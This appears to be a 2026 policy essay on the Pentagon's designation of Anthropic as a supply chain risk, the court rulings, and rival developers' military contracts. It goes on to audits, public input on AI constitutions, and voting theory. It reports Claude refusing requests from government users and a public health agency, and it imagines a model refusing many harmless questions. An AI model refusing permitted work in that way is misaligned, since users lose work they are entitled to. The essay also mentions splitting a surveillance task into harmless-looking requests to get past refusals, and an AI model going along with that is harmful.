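- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that protect government computer systems from sabotage and similar threats.
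- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

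### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon, in its justification for the measures, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and ruled that officials should have let the company respond before they acted. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal.

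The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

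On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

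The results may differ partly because the two laws have different scopes. The one before Judge Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Judge Lin noted that the company's limits had been in force for two years without causing alarm.

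She also gave the incidents little weight. In one, Claude refused some requests from a public health agency because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

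On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, even though Judge Lin found the wider measures unlawful.

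### A developer's responsibility and a government's authority

The courts were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether Anthropic's limits were right. Amodei defends the limits with two arguments. For weapons, he argues that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that Anthropic should not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. On this view, Anthropic was acting much like a tyre maker that won't sell its tyres for speeds at which they burst, which is not an attempt to control how its customers drive.

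The argument about surveillance applies even if Claude works perfectly. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, across a whole population. Amodei thinks this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

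The government's case rests on democratic authority, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders cannot be sure what the technology will do if the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Judge Neomi Rao, who sided with Katsas, called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander who had to make such a call during an attack would be giving a company a part in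 military operations.

Anthropic replied that it had never wanted an operational role, and that its limits concern broad areas of use. The record leaves some doubt about this, because approving exceptions by phone would be an operational role. But the government's argument mainly supports switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do. That argument does little to justify forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

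Anthropic's position is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. It knows more than its customer about how its model fails, but it has no special standing to balance privacy against security for the whole country. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier forbade the military to use its model to defend a particular ally. Still, a company that refuses to take part is not deciding for the country, as long as the government can get a comparable model elsewhere.

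### Whether, who and what

People who argue about this dispute often run together whether the uses are wrong, who may decide, and what the words mean.

The two sides were fairly close on whether the uses are wrong. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and Parnell called it illegal. Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and thinks they "may prove critical" to national defence once they are reliable and have proper oversight. The disagreement over these weapons is therefore partly factual, and better models could end it.

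People can also disagree about what "mass surveillance" means. If an agency legally bought the location records of 50 million phones and asked a model to list everyone who attended a protest, Amodei would count this as mass surveillance. An official who, like Parnell, treats mass surveillance as illegal could answer that using legally bought records doesn't count.

"Autonomous" is just as hard to define. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. If a model chose a hundred targets an hour and a tired officer approved each one with a click, the weapon would fall outside that definition, even though the officer would exercise very little judgement.

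Better definitions might have produced a contract, since Michael thought on 4 March that the two sides were close to agreement. But better wording would not have settled who may decide which uses to allow. Hegseth objected to any limit that a supplier added to the law, however clearly worded, while Amodei objected that the law permitted too much.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Google followed in April, and Fortune (2026) reports that xAI had also agreed to "any lawful purpose". The table compares the terms Anthropic wanted to keep with OpenAI's published terms and press accounts of Google's. The Jerusalem Post notes that Reuters could not verify the accounts of Google's terms.

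| | Anthropic (rejected) | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most lawful uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended for" use without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Not intended for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
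| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs its own safeguards | Google adjusts safeguards at the government's request and has no veto |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": Anthropic's two, and a ban on using OpenAI's models for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI describes its safeguards as stronger than those in any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

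The contract is narrower than the red lines. OpenAI's red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract bans using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to operate without human control, the Pentagon could use the model to direct it without breaking this clause, so the clause does not specify the red line in Richardson's sense. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the clauses OpenAI quotes, the only law or policy cited with a date is the Pentagon's directive on testing such weapons.

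OpenAI got better wording on surveillance after the announcement. Language added on 2 March rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap, because an analyst searching millions of phone records for foreign spies could argue that any tracking of Americans was incidental.

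Google once had a much stricter commitment. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list, which included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed these limits on 4 February 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A letter from Senator Markey's office criticised the new language as vague. The 2018 list was also open to dispute, for instance about a weapon's principal purpose, but employees could use it to identify which projects they could object to.

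Google's executives explained the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI development (Fortune (2025)). In 2026, nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the classified contract, but Google signed the contract anyway.

### Values, interests or authority

The companies' beliefs about the two uses explain little of this pattern. OpenAI says it shares both of Anthropic's red lines, yet it signed, and Google's reported contract mentions the same two dangers.

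Commercial interests are a better explanation of why companies signed than of why Anthropic refused. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It may have gained goodwill among customers and staff, and Michael accused it of using the talks for publicity. But a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's clause. Google also passed up possible revenue when it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

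A dispute over authority best explains the Pentagon's refusal. Officials could say they did not want the two uses and still reject a supplier's right to forbid them. They accepted limits from OpenAI that largely follow the government's laws and policies, and Google's contract reportedly rules out a veto by the company.

The Pentagon let OpenAI keep "full discretion" over its safeguards, which weakens this explanation because those safeguards could block a lawful request in practice, while Anthropic's contract terms could not. Officials may have cared more about the principle than about practical control, or they may have trusted OpenAI more. If Judge Lin is right about the motive, a disagreement over authority explains why the contract failed, but officials made the designation out of anger at public criticism.

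Disagreement over authority is itself a disagreement about values, since people with the same facts and interests could still disagree about who should decide. But the parties can resolve it without agreeing about surveillance. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude the practice, and Anthropic would have less reason to demand a separate limit. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as far from passing any such limits on military AI.

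### Checking a promise on classified systems

Anthropic's two limits were specific enough to reject, but nobody outside the government could have checked whether the Pentagon followed them. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The version for national security users scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. This lack of access helped Anthropic in California, because it could hardly sabotage a deployed model during a war without access to it. But it also meant that Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a leak.

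Training the model to refuse certain requests could give some protection without anyone monitoring its use. But a model may be unable to determine whether a set of records concerns Americans, and an analyst can divide a large surveillance project into harmless-looking requests. A refusal inside a classified system would also give the public no evidence.

OpenAI has more ways to check compliance. It runs the model on cloud servers instead of handing it over, screens requests with software, and involves staff with security clearances. It says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also argues that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a cloud model could still pick targets for a weapon that stays connected.

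If OpenAI found a breach, it could end the contract, but it would lose a customer, and its cleared staff could not freely publish classified details. The public would have to trust two parties that both have reasons to keep quiet. Google's undertaking is even harder to check because outsiders cannot read the full terms, which are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

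Someone with access to classified material could check how the military uses a model, even when the evidence must stay secret. A contract could require the Pentagon to keep records of that use and let its inspector general, who has such access, examine a sample each year. The inspector general could report in secret to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces, and publish only whether the military had stayed within the contract's limits. This would also fit the government's argument about authority, since public officials, not the supplier, would judge whether the military had complied.

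## Agreeing on commitments without agreeing on values

An army officer and a pacifist could both support a rule that a human must approve every target a weapon attacks. The officer may think today's AI models make too many mistakes, while the pacifist may want to make killing slower and harder. They can accept the rule without agreeing on the reason for it. If AI developers, governments and campaigners can often agree in this way, their different values need not prevent a common list of commitments.

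### Overlapping consensus, incompletely theorised agreement and compromise

John Rawls used the idea of an **overlapping consensus** to explain how people with different religions and moral beliefs can support the same political system. In an overlapping consensus, people share principles of justice, and each supports them from their own moral view. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, gives the example of Catholics who accept Rawls's account of justice because of their natural law tradition, and secular humanists who accept much the same account for other reasons.

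People reach an **incompletely theorised agreement** when they agree on a particular decision or practice, and on narrow reasons for it, but leave fundamental principles aside. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (1995), describes how people who disagree about something abstract look for agreement on something more specific. Suppose two judges must decide whether a school was allowed to search a pupil's phone. One values privacy for its own sake and the other distrusts officials, but both can rule that the search was wrong because the school had no evidence against the pupil.

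*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also applies the term to agreement on abstract wording, such as "freedom of speech", among people who disagree about larger questions. Such agreement can help a country adopt a constitution. But a company needs agreement on particulars before it knows what to do, and writers on AI policy mostly use the term in that narrower sense.

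In a **compromise**, each side accepts less than it wants because it cannot get more. Rawls called such a political arrangement a modus vivendi, and argued in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that an arrangement resting only on the interests of individuals or groups cannot be stable, because it depends on circumstances that happen to coincide. Breakey (2013) explains that people in an overlapping consensus are committed to the shared principles and are not just waiting until their own side has more power.

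The table applies the three ideas to external audits of AI models.

| | What the parties agree on | Why each party accepts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | A moral principle | It fits that party's own moral view | All believe that nobody should expose the public to serious danger without independent scrutiny. One appeals to human dignity, another to the harm it prevents. |
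| Incompletely theorised agreement | A course of action | It serves that party's aims, which the others may not share | All want an auditor to examine frontier models before release. One fears biological weapons, another biased software. |
| Compromise | A course of action | It is the best that party can get | A campaigner wants four audits a year and a developer wants none. They settle on one. |

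The text of a commitment rarely shows which of these lies behind it. A promise of one audit a year could come from any of the three, and outsiders may find out which only when circumstances change. If the campaigner in the last row lost influence, the developer would probably drop the audit, but a developer that wanted the audit for its own reasons would keep it.

### The commission that agreed on cases

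In the mid-1970s a national commission advised the United States Congress on the ethics of research on human beings. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians. They had to recommend, for instance, when researchers could use young children or prisoners as subjects. One commentator expected them to settle "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five.

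The philosopher Toulmin worked with the commission for several years. *Equity and Principles* (Toulmin, 1982) reports that its members came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, and never split into scientists and non-scientists. They agreed as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. But, in Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". When they asked which principles justified their conclusions, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones.

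Toulmin adds that the members were more certain of their particular judgements, such as what consent a study of five-year-olds required, than of the principles that supposedly supported them. Discussing principles made the group look more divided than it was.

This is one staff member's recollection, and others give principles a larger role. National Academies' *Moral Epistemology* notes that the commission's own Belmont Report set out the general principles behind its recommendations. Beauchamp notes that the commission struggled with principles from 1974 onwards. Both accounts can be right if the members shared a few broad principles but held them for different reasons. That may be why National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* treats the commission as a type of overlapping consensus. Since the members also agreed on detailed recommendations, Sunstein's idea fits at least as well.

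AI companies and governments have mostly done the opposite, agreeing first on abstract principles, most recently in the Dumfries House Principles, and leaving the particulars for later. Such agreement, like the wide support for transparency in the 2019 count of guidelines, is easy to reach because nobody yet knows what they will have to give up.

A group that used the commission's method would start with a case that hardly anyone disputes. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives novices working instructions for making nerve gas, and the developer releases the model without telling anyone. Almost everyone would condemn this. The group could then change one detail at a time:

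- The developer warns the government but not the public.
- The model helps only trained chemists.
- The test result is uncertain, and a better test would take six months.

The members would probably start to disagree at some point, but they would know exactly what they disagreed about, and they could write a rule for the cases before that point.

The commission had an easier task than frontier developers in one respect, because most of its members were not scientists and it was advising on research in general. Developers that agree on a list of commitments are making rules for their own products, and each rule may help a competitor. Toulmin's report is therefore good evidence that people with different moral outlooks can agree on details, but weak evidence that rival companies can agree on them.

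### An incompletely theorised agreement on AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to a split among people who work on AI policy. Some concentrate on present harms, such as biased software and surveillance. Others worry more about future systems that might threaten whole societies. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups cooperate on selected policies without having to agree on which problem matters more.

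They think this approach suits disagreements that meet two conditions. Nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon, and the parties face a shared practical problem that cannot wait. They suggest four areas where both groups could support the same policies:

- **Publishing research that people could misuse.** One group may fear new tools for criminals, and the other the eventual open development of very advanced AI.
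- **Military uses of AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together on international rules.
- **Disinformation.** A society that cannot tell true reports from false ones will handle both present and future dangers badly.
- **Hidden manipulation.** One group objects to companies and officials steering people's behaviour now. The other fears that a future government could use such tools to fix its own values in place permanently.

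Stix and Maas argue from history that divided experts lose influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced debate on a complicated subject to two hostile camps. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These examples support presenting a united front, but they are weaker evidence for agreeing on commitments for different reasons, because the missile scientists also shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked.

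The proposal is also addressed to scholars and advocates, who would not have to pay for the policies they recommend. A developer might share all of an advocate's concerns and still object to the expense. Applying the idea to developers' commitments therefore requires the further assumption that developers either have their own reasons to accept the cost or can't avoid it.

### The example of external audits

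External audits are a good test because so many experts and AI companies support them. The public seems sympathetic too. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That result is about standards in general, so an auditor can't use it to decide which dangers to look for.

Supporters of independent scrutiny have stated different concerns, which would lead an auditor to examine different things.

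| Supporters | Concern | What an auditor would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the White House accord | Whether their controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks work | Safety tests and safeguards |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI that builds better AI without human guidance | How much research the models do, and who supervises it |
| MAP-AI, the group of human rights campaigners | Biased outputs, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers | Results for different groups of people, customers' uses of the model, and working conditions |

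The parties could all agree that the auditor should not depend on the developer for other business, and that it should see internal records, start by a fixed date and be free to publish its findings. These rules make sense whether the auditor is checking if an AI system helps with weapons or if it makes unfair loan decisions, so the parties don't need to discuss their reasons for accepting them.

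The parties' reasons for wanting an audit start to matter when someone has to decide what the auditor must look for. Suppose the contract pays for 1,000 hours of work. People who fear biological weapons might want 800 hours spent on dangerous capabilities, while campaigners against discrimination might want 800 spent on bias. The parties could compromise on 500 hours for each subject, or they could satisfy both groups by paying for 1,600 hours, if the developer agreed to the cost.

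Money cannot settle what counts as a good result. Suppose the auditor finds that a model refuses to answer almost every dangerous chemistry question, but also 30% of harmless ones. Someone who cares mainly about weapons might pass the model, while someone who wants scientists in poor countries to benefit from AI might consider refusing so many harmless questions a serious fault. The same supporters may also disagree about consequences, such as whether a model may go on sale if it passes the weapons tests but treats one ethnic group worse.

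Parties to an incompletely theorised agreement can settle who the auditor is, what access it has, when it starts and whether it publishes its findings. They are much less likely to agree on the pass mark. They could leave the pass mark out and have the auditor publish its findings, but a developer could then release a model that did badly in the audit.

### Whether such agreements last

One objection is that an agreement supported for different reasons will break as soon as those reasons favour different actions. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle. Because the parties skipped the underlying questions, they may not know which future events would end their cooperation. For example, a campaigner who supports audits as a step towards licensing can work with a developer who supports them as a way to avoid licensing, until a legislator proposes a licence.

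Agreements can also hide conflicts that people ought to discuss. According to Stix and Maas, two groups that quickly settle on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. People affected by a decision may also be entitled to its reasons. *The Age of Mixed Results*, a *New Republic* review of a book by Sunstein, argues that judges owe the public their reasons. Likewise, a developer whose product fails an audit needs to know why, and hearing only that the auditors agreed for various reasons would not help it fix the product.

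How brittle an agreement is depends partly on whether any one party can end it by leaving. Suppose four parties support audits for independent reasons, and each has a 20% chance of losing its reason within a year. If the audits stop as soon as one party leaves, they have a 41% chance of lasting the year (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If they continue as long as any two parties still support them, the chance is 97%. Voluntary commitments are closer to the first case when companies refuse to act without their rivals, while a law is closer to the second because it stays in force until enough legislators vote to repeal it.

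Moral agreement is not permanent either, and temporary agreements can still be useful. The 1972 missile treaty lasted thirty years before the United States left it in 2002. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that a society can use incompletely theorised agreements to make progress even though its members disagree about what progress is. An agreement to audit every frontier model for three years would produce evidence about which audits find real problems, which the parties could use when they renegotiated. Stix and Maas describe incompletely theorised agreements as a stopgap and accept that deeper debate is necessary in the longer term.

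Stix and Maas warn against vague agreements. If the parties agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they have postponed the debate about principles without getting a policy in return. Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certificate for products that pass specified safety tests. But the parties may be unable to agree on which tests to use.

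### Asking the public

When people can't settle a disagreement by argument, they can still agree on a procedure for deciding, as they do in parliaments and courts. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to rules for AI models.

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment that let members of the public write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. The participants were 1,002 American adults who had already heard of generative AI, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and nonsense.

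The researchers chose statements with high support in both of two opinion groups, rather than simply those with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into these groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of support in one group by the share in the other. If 95% of a group of 650 people and 40% of a group of 350 support a statement, its overall support is 76%, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with roughly 85% support in both groups.

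*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, since a statement needs far more than a majority and a single opinion group can block it. But the method protects only groups that the software finds. If a tenth of the people in each group had a disability and all of them opposed a statement, the statement could still score 0.81.

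Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public emphasized impartiality more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics.

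The effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reports that the earlier version was a list of principles, and that Anthropic now wants its models to apply broad principles with good judgement instead of following specific rules mechanically. Single rules chosen by vote fit less obviously into this approach.

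The participants also voted on each statement separately, so nobody decided what should happen when two statements conflict. A person could agree both that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should not say racist things, but these conflict when a user asks for a racist joke. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that people need to make more of them. The participants had agreed mostly on general statements, much as companies did with their principles.

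For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular cases. Each person considered between 5 and 20 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

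People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the rules, because the model had earlier been trained on human preference data and may sometimes have predicted what people like instead of applying the Spec.

OpenAI used the differences to draft changes, which went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, describes three results:

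- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the subject.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants wanted, because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

The refusal seems reasonable, because a participant who sees one tailored letter may find it harmless, while the danger comes from sending a different letter to each of a million voters. The refusal also shows that participants could only advise. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

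*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same participants, recorded the reasons for their preferences. In one example, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women as leaders without getting sued. Participants wanted the answer to warn about legal penalties, challenge stereotypes and mention the business advantages of having women in charge. Some wanted a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold. Using AI and human review, the researchers reduced such lists to at most four compatible criteria. In this case they kept the legal warning, the challenge to stereotypes and the business case, and added a ban on encouraging job adverts for men only. They left out the moral objection and the neutral tone.

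The shorter list resembles an incompletely theorised agreement, since people who care about law, equality or profit could all accept an answer that followed it. But the participants did not negotiate it. The method favours the criteria with the highest average ratings, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the results often reflect the dominant views in the group. Averaging also hid much disagreement. Scores from the shorter lists ordered pairs of answers as the crowd's averaged ranking did 76% of the time, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

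Both companies asked the public how their models should behave, but neither held a vote on its own conduct, such as whether OpenAI should admit auditors or when Anthropic should delay a model. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes putting the pace of development before a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and national governments. The assembly could avoid the companies' conflict of interest, but developers would have to obey it only if governments gave it power over them.

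Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a procedure of their own, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees that body, and Austin objects that no equivalent agency oversees the new authority. The authority could decide what auditors must look for, but people who distrust the companies would have little reason to accept its decision.

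### When a vote has no winner

Even a fair vote can fail to produce a stable decision. Suppose three parties must choose one commitment for all frontier developers. The options are pausing development at a danger threshold (P), auditing models (A) and publishing test results (Q).

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | A | Q |
| 2 | A | Q | P |
| 3 | Q | P | A |

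Parties 1 and 3 prefer pausing to auditing, parties 1 and 2 prefer auditing to publishing, and parties 2 and 3 prefer publishing to pausing. Each party has a consistent ranking, but whichever option the group chooses, two of the three parties would rather have another one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

The chair can then decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the parties first vote between pausing and auditing, pausing wins and then loses to publishing. If they first vote between auditing and publishing, auditing wins and then loses to pausing. The option that enters last always wins, so a developer that opposed a pause would want a chair who put pausing in the first vote.

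In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this is not just a defect of voting on pairs. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
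- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority votes on pairs fail the first condition, as the example shows. Awarding points avoids circles but fails the third condition. Suppose three parties rank pausing first, auditing second and publishing third, while two rank auditing first, publishing second and pausing third. If a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none, auditing beats pausing by 7 points to 6. If publishing, which nobody ranked first, is no longer an option, pausing beats auditing by three votes to two. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about pausing or auditing.

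Arrow's theorem shows that no method works perfectly for all possible rankings. Groups can still make reasonable decisions, and not every vote is arbitrary, because many actual rankings cause no trouble. If three parties each ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a circle. The theorem also assumes that people only rank the options, so it doesn't rule out methods that take account of how strongly people feel, although those methods give people a reason to exaggerate.

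Circles cannot arise among three parties if they all place the options on the same scale from mild to strict and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Here, publishing is the mildest option and pausing the strictest. Party 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it prefers both extremes to auditing, the middle option. If it ranked auditing second, auditing would beat each of the other options by two votes to one.

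Party 3 might have a good reason for its ranking. It may think a secret audit falsely reassures the public, so it is safer for developers to stop if they won't publish their results. In that case the parties could consider an audit whose findings the auditor must publish. Nobody could discover that option from the rankings alone, because they leave out the parties' reasons.
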